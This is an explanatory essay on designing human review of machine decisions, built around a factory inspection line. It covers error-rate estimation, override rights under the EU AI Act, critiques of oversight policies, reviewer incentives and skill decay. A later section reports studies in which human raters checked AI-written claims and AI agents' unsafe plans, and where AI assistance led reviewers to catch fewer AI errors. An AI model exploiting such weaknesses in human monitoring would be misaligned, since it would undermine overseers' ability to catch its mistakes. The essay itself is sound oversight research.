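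If errors can depend on each other in any way at all, verdicts alone reveal nothing about prevalence, as Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove. Outside evidence about accuracy restores some limits. Suppose audits show that the machine's hit rate is at least 85% and its false-alarm rate at most 7%. Since it flags 13.5% of items, the prevalence must lie between

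(0.135 − 0.07) / 0.93 ≈ 7%  and  0.135 / 0.85 ≈ 16%

### Testing the disagreements

The laboratory test is most useful on items where the human and the machine disagree. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the item doesn't change the difference between their error counts. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing only the disagreements is enough to rank the two by accuracy but not by F1 score, because items on which both agree can change the F1 ranking.

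The human and the machine disagree on 152 of the 1,000 items on the line. Testing those items would show that the machine is right on about 103.5 and the human on 48.5. The difference of 55 equals the difference between the human's 110 errors and the machine's 55.

The manager can also use the same tests to decide when to defer. Items that only the machine flags include 2.25 sound ones for every defective one, and items that only the human flags include 10.7. The manager should follow the machine when the cost ratio is between these two numbers, and this way of finding the range doesn't assume independence. The manager still needs an audit of items that both inspectors pass, because the defects they both miss are found only among those items.

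One batch gives only a rough answer. The human-only pile has about 8 defects among 94 items, which is compatible with a true share of 4% to 16%. The upper end of the range could therefore be anywhere from 5 to 25.

### How many items to test

Suppose the manager wants to tell a hit rate of 0.80 from one of 0.90. A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, and would report a difference where none exists one time in 20. If each party inspects its own sample, the number of known defects each needs is

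[1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.10)]² / 0.10² ≈ 200

where 0.85 is the average of the two hit rates. At 10% prevalence, finding 200 defects takes about 2,000 verified items for each party. At 1% prevalence it takes 20,000.

Giving both parties the same items reduces the work:

| Design | Defects needed in total | Items inspected | Laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items for each party | 400 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
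| Same items, independent misses | 200 | 2,000 | about 300 |
| Same items, shared misses (hairline cracks) | 140 | 1,400 | about 200 |

The last two rows need few tests because the manager tests only the disagreements. Shared misses also reduce the number of items the study needs, because when both parties find the same items difficult, the difference between their scores varies less by chance. If each party tended to catch what the other missed, the study would need more items.

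### What a wrong choice costs

At a cost ratio of 5, following the human instead of the machine raises the cost from 95 to 190 units per 1,000 items. The expected loss from uncertainty is this difference of 95 multiplied by the chance of choosing the wrong party. Suppose both inspect the same trial items, the laboratory tests the disagreements, and the manager then follows whichever party had the lower total cost:

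| Trial items | Chance of choosing the human | Expected loss per 1,000 later items |
|---|---|---|
| None (coin toss) | 50% | 48 |
| 100 | about 14% | 13 |
| 200 | about 6% | 6 |
| 500 | under 1% | under 1 |

A trial of 500 items is therefore enough for a small factory, though it falls well short of the usual statistical standard for comparing hit rates. A factory that inspects a million items a year would still expect to lose about 700 units, so a longer trial may be worthwhile. If the two parties were closer in ability, the manager would choose wrongly more often but lose less each time.

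The party that is more reliable overall can be less reliable on some types of item. In the earlier example, the machine finds all the obvious defects but only half of the hairline cracks. Suppose another human finds 80% of both. If 20 of every 100 defects are cracks, the machine finds 90 defects and this human finds 80, but the human finds 16 of the cracks and the machine only 10. The manager should therefore estimate reliability separately for each type of item that can be recognised before anyone knows whether it is defective, such as parts made from a crack-prone alloy. This takes more data, since collecting 50 cracks would require about 2,500 items.

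### Why referred cases give a distorted picture

When an inspection line refers difficult items to a person, its records of both parties' accuracy are misleading. Take the machine that is right on 98% of the easier three quarters of items and 66% of the rest, and suppose a human would be right on 92% and 80%. Over all items, they are almost equally accurate, at 90% and 89%. But if the machine keeps the easy items and refers the others, its recorded accuracy will be 98% and the human's will be 80%. A manager who trusted those figures might stop referring items, and overall accuracy would fall from 93.5% to 90%.

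Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, address this problem in a procedure for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to deploy with human review. They calculate

reliability of the whole system = share kept × accuracy on kept cases + share referred × reviewers' accuracy on referred cases

and warn that the last term may change with the referral threshold, because a more selective rule may send reviewers harder cases. They don't measure this effect. In their test on 750 clinical audit cases, they assume that reviewers resolve 90% of referred cases correctly, whichever cases those are.

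They do calculate how much each result depends on the assumption. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the target of 76% reliability on cases that the researchers hadn't used to set its threshold. With Claude Opus 5, the system would still qualify if reviewers were right on only 69% of referred cases. With GPT-5.6-Luna, reviewers would have to be right on 89%, so the system would fail if the cases were even slightly harder than assumed.

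Setting the threshold and measuring reliability on the same cases would add another bias, because the threshold that looks best on those cases does so partly by chance. When Chatrath and colleagues chose thresholds that only just met the target on the first half of the cases, 46% of the resulting systems met it on the second half. Requiring a margin of five percentage points raised this to 95%.

To compare the human and the machine fairly, the manager can send a small random sample of all items to both, whatever the machine's score, and keep the results separate from those for referred items.

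### When the estimates go out of date

A change in the items can reverse the ranking even if neither inspector changes. For example, a machine might find half of all cracks and every other defect, while a human finds 80% of each. If a new supplier's parts raise the share of cracks among defects from 20% to 60%, the machine's hit rate falls from 90% to 70%, below the human's. Their hit rates are equal when cracks make up 40% of defects.

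Chatrath and colleagues tie each result to a particular version of the agent, its tools and the kind of cases it handles. A material change to any of these means running the agent again. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the old records are enough for a new calculation. The same applies to people, since a new inspector may have different error rates from the one in the trial.

Between trials, the manager can watch for gradual changes by planting defects and tracking the results with CUSUM, the running total that can't fall below zero. To detect a drop in the machine's hit rate from 0.90 to 0.80, the manager adds log(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 for each miss and subtracts log(0.90/0.80) = 0.12 for each hit. With an alarm at 3, the manager would detect the drop after about 55 planted defects on average, and would get a false alarm roughly once in every 650.

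The machine's flag rate is easier to collect but is a much weaker signal. The same drop would lower it only from 13.5% to 12.5% of items, and a small fall in prevalence could have the same effect. Planted defects have the opposite weakness, because they stay the same when real defects change. A machine could keep finding every planted scratch while missing a new kind of crack, so the manager still needs random audits of the items that both inspectors pass.

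## What this means for human oversight of automated decisions

On the inspection line, the manager chooses how to combine the human's and the machine's verdicts. When a program decides who gets a benefit or whose face matches a watch list, what a human reviewer may do with the machine's verdict is usually set by law or agency policy. That law or policy is in effect a combination rule, even if it doesn't mention error rates.

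### Override rights as combination rules

Suppose the reviewer judges each item without regard to the machine's verdict and reverses that verdict wherever the policy permits. On the line, each power then gives a familiar rule:

| What the reviewer may do | Resulting rule | Cost ratios at which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Clear flags only | Both must flag | 0.06 to 2.25 |
| Nothing | Follow the machine | 2.25 to 10.7 |
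| Add flags only | Either may flag | 10.7 to 385 |
| Reverse any verdict | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer |

Letting a human reviewer clear flags suits decisions where a false alarm is the worse error, such as whether to cut off someone's benefits for suspected fraud. When a miss is far worse, as in deciding whether to let a bag onto an aircraft, it makes sense to let the reviewer add flags.

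With an unrestricted override, the ideal reviewer would lower the line's cost from 95 to about 68 at a cost ratio of 5, but a reviewer who ignored the machine would double the cost at any cost ratio.

The manager can tell whether overrides do harm by checking how often they are right. By the usual threshold for rejecting an item, added flags pay only if more than 1/(1 + *r*) of them are right, and clearances only if more than *r*/(1 + *r*) are:

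| | Added flags | Clearances |
|---|---|---|
| Share that must be right at *r* = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Share that must be right at *r* = 5 | 17% | 83% |
| Share that must be right at *r* = 20 | 5% | 95% |
| Share that is right for the line's human | 9% | 69% |

An override can be right most of the time and still do harm. At a cost ratio of 5, the human's clearances are right 69% of the time, but they raise the cost by about 50 units because each missed defect is so expensive.

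People may also use an override in the wrong direction. Suppose a court considers jailing a harmless defendant ten times as bad as releasing a dangerous one, a cost ratio of 0.1. With the line's error rates, the judge should then be able to release defendants whom the machine flags, but not to jail those it passes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that judges in several US jurisdictions frequently do the opposite, detaining defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Allowing judges to override only to release would prevent this, but not bias, since they could still release white defendants more readily than Black defendants with the same score.

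### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act gives people broad power to override "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

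Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts.

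The two-person check adds a third inspector to the both-must-flag rule, and its value depends on how independent the two people are. Green reports that Detroit's police chief admitted that the city's facial recognition system was wrong 96% of the time, so a match has a 4% chance of being right. If a person with the same error rates as the line's human inspector confirms the match, that probability rises to 25%. A second, independent confirmation raises it to 73%, but if the second person repeats the first one's mistakes, it stays at 25%.

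Real verifiers may add less than this. Green notes that police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

### The case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that none of these approaches has good evidence behind it.

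An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone approve the machine's decisions without examining them. Policies that let people override the machine at their discretion require them to know when it is wrong, and most studies find that they override it at the wrong times. Policies that ask for meaningful human input don't define it, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to override the machine, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. However, the ability to override rarely improves decisions, explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and training doesn't eliminate automation bias.

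Frequent agreement with the machine is a poor test of whether a decision is really automated, though some official guidance treats it as a sign. On the line at equal costs, the ideal reviewer would reverse only about 44 of the machine's 1,000 verdicts. A reviewer who disagreed more often to look independent would make more mistakes.

Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes bad algorithms acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. If a score may not change a sentence, it can't improve one. Green adds that oversight shifts blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the investigators, although he and the vendors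 had chosen to use the system.

Instead, Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency would then have to make the justification available for public review and get approval before using the algorithm.

People also make mistakes without algorithms, and in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, human–AI teams did better on average than people alone. Rejecting an algorithm because reviewers can't catch its errors could therefore lead to more errors. Green's procedure partly addresses this problem, because an agency could present such a comparison as evidence. The agency would still have to show that its own staff make better decisions with its own algorithm, which seems reasonable when the decision is whether to jail someone.

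The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, reaches a similar diagnosis. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes several mistaken assumptions behind human oversight:

- **The machine will recognise unusual cases and hand them over.** A symptom checker used by Britain's health service missed signs of heart attacks, according to the healthcare regulator. A machine that is confidently wrong never triggers a referral.
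- **A decision isn't automated if a person makes it.** Police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers formally made the decisions but frequently followed the tool.
- **The reviewer has real authority.** When an algorithm adjusted British exam grades in 2020, about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm.
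- **People and machines naturally make up for each other's weaknesses.** Boeing expected pilots of the 737 MAX to handle the situations that its automatic stabiliser control could not. But the pilots had too little training and information to override the system in an emergency, and two aircraft crashed.

Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says an organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself. On an inspection line, the organisation should assume that the rule is "follow the machine" until it has evidence that reviewers improve the outcome.

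Some researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, would, with a few exceptions, keep machines out of high-stakes decisions unless the machines are significantly better than people at that decision. People watch a poor machine closely, and they can safely leave a nearly perfect one unsupervised. A machine is dangerous when it is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still makes serious mistakes. These researchers would rather divide a decision into parts and give the machine only the parts it can do almost perfectly without supervision.

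This argument is weaker when the machine is better on both kinds of error. Even if the reviewer on the line approves everything without looking, the cost is still half what it would be if the manager relied on the human alone. Complacency is more dangerous when the machine's errors are more harmful than a person's, or when nobody has tested the machine under the conditions in which it will work.

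### The case for a human last word

People also defend human control on grounds other than accuracy. *Justice by Algorithm*, a paper on criminal sentencing, argues that condemning an offender is a valuable part of a sentence, and that algorithms threaten this value even if they only advise the judge. It therefore calls for "meaningful public control" of sentencing algorithms even if they are as good as human judges. Evidence about error rates can't refute this argument, but the argument doesn't support an override as the remedy, because a judge who can reject the advice is still being advised by an algorithm.

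Naming an accountable person to make any decision that seriously affects someone's life, as some also propose, doesn't give that person much influence over it. By Douer and Meyer's measure, even the ideal reviewer on the line contributes only about 31% of the decision at equal costs. It would make more sense to hold reviewers responsible for how they examine a case, and to hold the people who chose the machine responsible for its error rates.

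The case for letting people contest a decision is stronger. Suppose the items on the line are benefit claims and the defective ones are fraudulent. The machine flags 90 fraudulent claims and 45 honest ones, and a human reviews a flagged claim only if the claimant appeals. If 60% of the honest claimants and 20% of the fraudulent ones appeal, the reviewer sees 27 honest claims and 18 fraudulent ones. With the usual error rates, the reviewer clears about 24 of the honest claims and 4 of the fraudulent ones.

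These clearances are right 87% of the time, compared with 69% if the reviewer looks at every flagged claim. At a cost ratio of 5, clearances must be right at least 83% of the time to lower the total cost. Appeals therefore lower it from 95 to about 89, while reviewing every flagged claim would raise it. Accuracy improves because claimants know whether they are honest when they decide whether to appeal, not because the reviewer is more skilled.

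This depends on honest people being more likely to appeal. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to request a review, and that the harm may happen before the review ends. If only 20% of honest claimants appealed, the clearances would again be right 69% of the time, and the appeals would raise the total cost by about 10 units. An agency that relies on appeals should therefore make them easy and suspend the penalty until someone has heard the case.

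Others defend giving a human the final say because no designer can foresee every case. Green cites Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context, but also Huq, who advises against a general right to a human decision. The EDPS gives the example of a Tesla on autopilot that in 2016 failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A person can help in such a case only if they are paying attention and have time to react.

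The loss from this protection depends on how the person uses it. If the human inspector replaced every machine verdict with their own at a cost ratio of 5, then for every 1,000 items they would have to prevent one mistake as bad as 19 ordinary misses just to offset the loss. If they overrode the machine only when they had information it lacked, such as that a supplier had changed its steel, the loss would be far smaller. I would therefore be wary of any defence of human override that leaves out when the person should use it.

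### Why reviewers stop checking

Even a reviewer with the right powers may stop using them as the machine improves. Bastani and Cachon call this the human–AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that checking takes effort, and a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has little reason to check.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a general version of the model. The machine is wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses how much effort to make, which determines the share *s* of the machine's errors they catch. When they don't catch an error, they submit the machine's answer. The employer can't observe effort and pays according to whether the final answers are correct.

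Suppose that catching a share *s* of the errors costs the reviewer *s*²/2 units of effort per item, and that each correct answer earns *R*. Checking then raises the reviewer's expected pay by *R* × *p* × *s*, and the best choice for the reviewer is *s* = *R* × *p*. To get the reviewer to catch half of the errors, the employer must pay

*R* = 1/(2*p*)

The payment is 5 units per correct answer if the machine is wrong 10% of the time, 50 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and 500 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. In each case, the effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 units per item. Nearly all the money goes to answers the machine would have got right anyway.

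Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on correctness, it must grow without limit as the machine's error rate approaches zero, however complicated the payment rule. It may grow much more slowly than in this example.

The proof assumes that pay can never be negative. If the machine had a 1% error rate and the employer could fine the reviewer 50 units for each wrong answer, the reviewer would again catch half of the errors, and a fixed wage of 0.375 units per item would cover the effort and the expected fines. But a single fine would cancel the wages for more than 130 items, so few people would take the job.

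Yin and colleagues solve this by planting errors. On a small share of items, the employer shows the reviewer a wrong machine answer and pays a bonus if the reviewer corrects it. If 5% of the items contain planted errors and the bonus is 10 units, the reviewer catches half of the errors however accurate the machine is. The bonuses cost an average of 0.25 units per item. The reviewer must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones.

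When the only possible verdicts are "flag" and "pass", a reviewer could earn every bonus without inspecting anything, by reversing all of the machine's verdicts. The model rules this out by assuming that a reviewer who finds no error accepts the machine's answer. On a real inspection line, the manager would also have to reward the reviewer for leaving correct verdicts unchanged.

Referral also makes it cheaper to motivate people. If the machine is wrong on 1% of items and all its errors fall within a recognisable 5% of items, it is wrong on 20% of that group, so the employer needs to pay only 2.5 units per correct answer, and only for that group. This is consistent with Wharton's advice that a machine with predictable strengths and weaknesses is better for an organisation than one that is uniformly reliable. The need to motivate reviewers also favours letting them clear flags rather than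 add them. On the line, a third of the machine's flags are wrong but only about 1% of its passes, so a reviewer checking passed items has much less reason to stay alert.

### Skill as a reserve

A reviewer who stops practising may also lose the ability to check. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites an observational study of colonoscopy in several hospitals. In procedures done without AI, doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) 28.4% of the time before the hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but their effort or mix of patients could also have changed.

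Gan and Gan model human skill as a reserve for times when the automated checker fails. The person and the checker each provide evidence, and the squares of their d′ values add up. In most of the cases they study, a better checker reduces the benefit of extra human skill while the checker is working. An organisation that minimises its expected costs therefore pays for less practice. In a simulation with a false-alarm rate of 5%, this had a large effect on how many errors the organisation detected:

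| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Detection recovers because the organisation starts rebuilding skill when the checker fails. These results come from assumed costs and rates of forgetting, so they show that a better checker can leave people less prepared, but not how large the effect is in practice.

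The most informative checker still gives the best average result. Over a long history that includes failures, the organisation using it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation using the least informative one. Letting skill decline can therefore be reasonable if only the average matters, but not if the organisation must meet a minimum standard during every failure. In the simulation, guaranteeing that people could always detect at least half of the errors would raise the cost by about 15% with the most informative checker and would not raise it with the other two.

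An organisation can also respond to a failure by flagging items more readily. Accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% would raise detection from 21.5% to 50.6% when the best checker first fails. This may be better than keeping a large reserve if the organisation can delay or re-examine the extra flagged items.

If people lose 10% of their skill in each period and retraining after a failure takes four periods to help, they need to start with 1/0.9³ ≈ 1.37 times the required skill to still have enough in the fourth period. Gan and Gan measure this skill as the square of d′, minus the level of an untrained person. If that level is 0.25, as in their simulation, and the false-alarm rate stays at 0.10, a person who starts with a hit rate of 0.80 falls to about 0.71 by the fourth period. To still have a hit rate of 0.80 by then, the person must start at about 0.88.

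Some regulators already require practice. US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Gan and Gan point out that the AI Act requires competent overseers but doesn't specify how they should stay competent once a machine does the routine work. They recommend testing people both with and without the machine. A test with 100 defective and 100 sound items would estimate d′ to within about 0.5, which is precise enough to reveal a large loss of skill but not a gradual one.

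### Rating what AI systems write

Developers of AI systems also have people and machines inspect AI output, such as factual claims, proposed actions or answers to users' questions. The ratings help developers train and evaluate their systems.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI rater check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. The AI, which could search the web, judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed with the most common one. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the human raters' majority judgement was right 80.6% of the time.

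People judged 71.3% of the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Giving people those sentences and the AI the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold from among those that worked best on the same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones.

They then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, worked best, raising individual raters' accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI was right, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, this evidence did no detectable harm. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

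The EDPS suggests showing confidence levels to guard against automation bias. In this experiment, people who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence still relied on the AI too much.

Combining referral with the evidence display was 91.3% accurate, two points higher than referral alone. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the raters who saw the evidence could have taken part in the earlier experiments. When Jain and colleagues later tested more experienced raters without any help, referral alone was 90.3% accurate. By then, the evidence no longer improved accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. A display that helps new reviewers can therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

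Choosing between human and AI answers worked less well in later tests by Xu and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues. Shi and colleagues also tried two kinds of AI assistance for people. In one, people saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about.

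Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and on those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On descriptions of unsafe plans by AI agents, it fell from 89.7% to 81.2% and 84.9%.

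These comparisons were not designed to isolate the effect of assistance, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Even so, an organisation that measured only overall accuracy could adopt the second method as an improvement and end up with reviewers who catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. It should measure accuracy separately on the items the AI gets wrong, since those are the only items where a reviewer can improve the outcome.

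### Designing the review

For the inspection line at a cost ratio of 5, the manager could set up human review as follows:

1. **Decide what each error costs and who pays.** The costs should include harm to customers. In Gan and Gan's simulation with the intermediate checker, an organisation that bore only 30% of the harm from its errors kept so little human skill that detection at the start of a failure was 23%, compared with 50% if it bore all of the harm.
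2. **Measure both inspectors on the same items.** A trial of about 500 items is enough here, with laboratory tests on the disagreements and on a random sample of the agreements.
3. **Choose the default rule.** At this cost ratio, the machine decides and the human has no general power to reverse it. For a high-risk system in the EU, the manager would also have to check whether such a limit satisfies Article 14.
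4. **Refer the uncertain items.** If the machine gives calibrated probabilities, the manager can use the earlier referral rule, under which the human decides about 104 items.
5. **Show evidence before verdicts.** The human sees the part and its measurements, and records a verdict without seeing the machine's. The manager can test whether marking suspicious areas helps, and should repeat the test as the human gains experience.
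6. **Keep an exceptional override.** The human may hold any item if they can name a reason that the machine couldn't have known, such as a bad batch of steel. The laboratory tests these items where possible.
7. **Give the human a reason to look.** The manager plants about 20 items of known condition among the referred ones, some with correct machine verdicts and some with wrong ones, and rewards right answers on both.
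8. **Prepare for the machine to fail.** The human also judges about 50 randomly chosen items per batch without help, which provides practice and a record of unaided skill. If the machine stops working, relying on the human costs 190 units per 1,000 items, or about 235 if the human's hit rate has dropped to 0.71.
9. **Review the powers regularly.** If fewer than one in six of the human's added flags turn out to be right, or fewer than five in six of the clearances, the manager should narrow the override or find out what is misleading the human.

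The human makes about 174 looks per batch under this arrangement, compared with 1,000 for full inspection. About 70 of the 174 are for practice and measurement and don't directly improve the current batch. A manager who cut them to save money would notice no difference until the machine failed or the human's judgement got worse.
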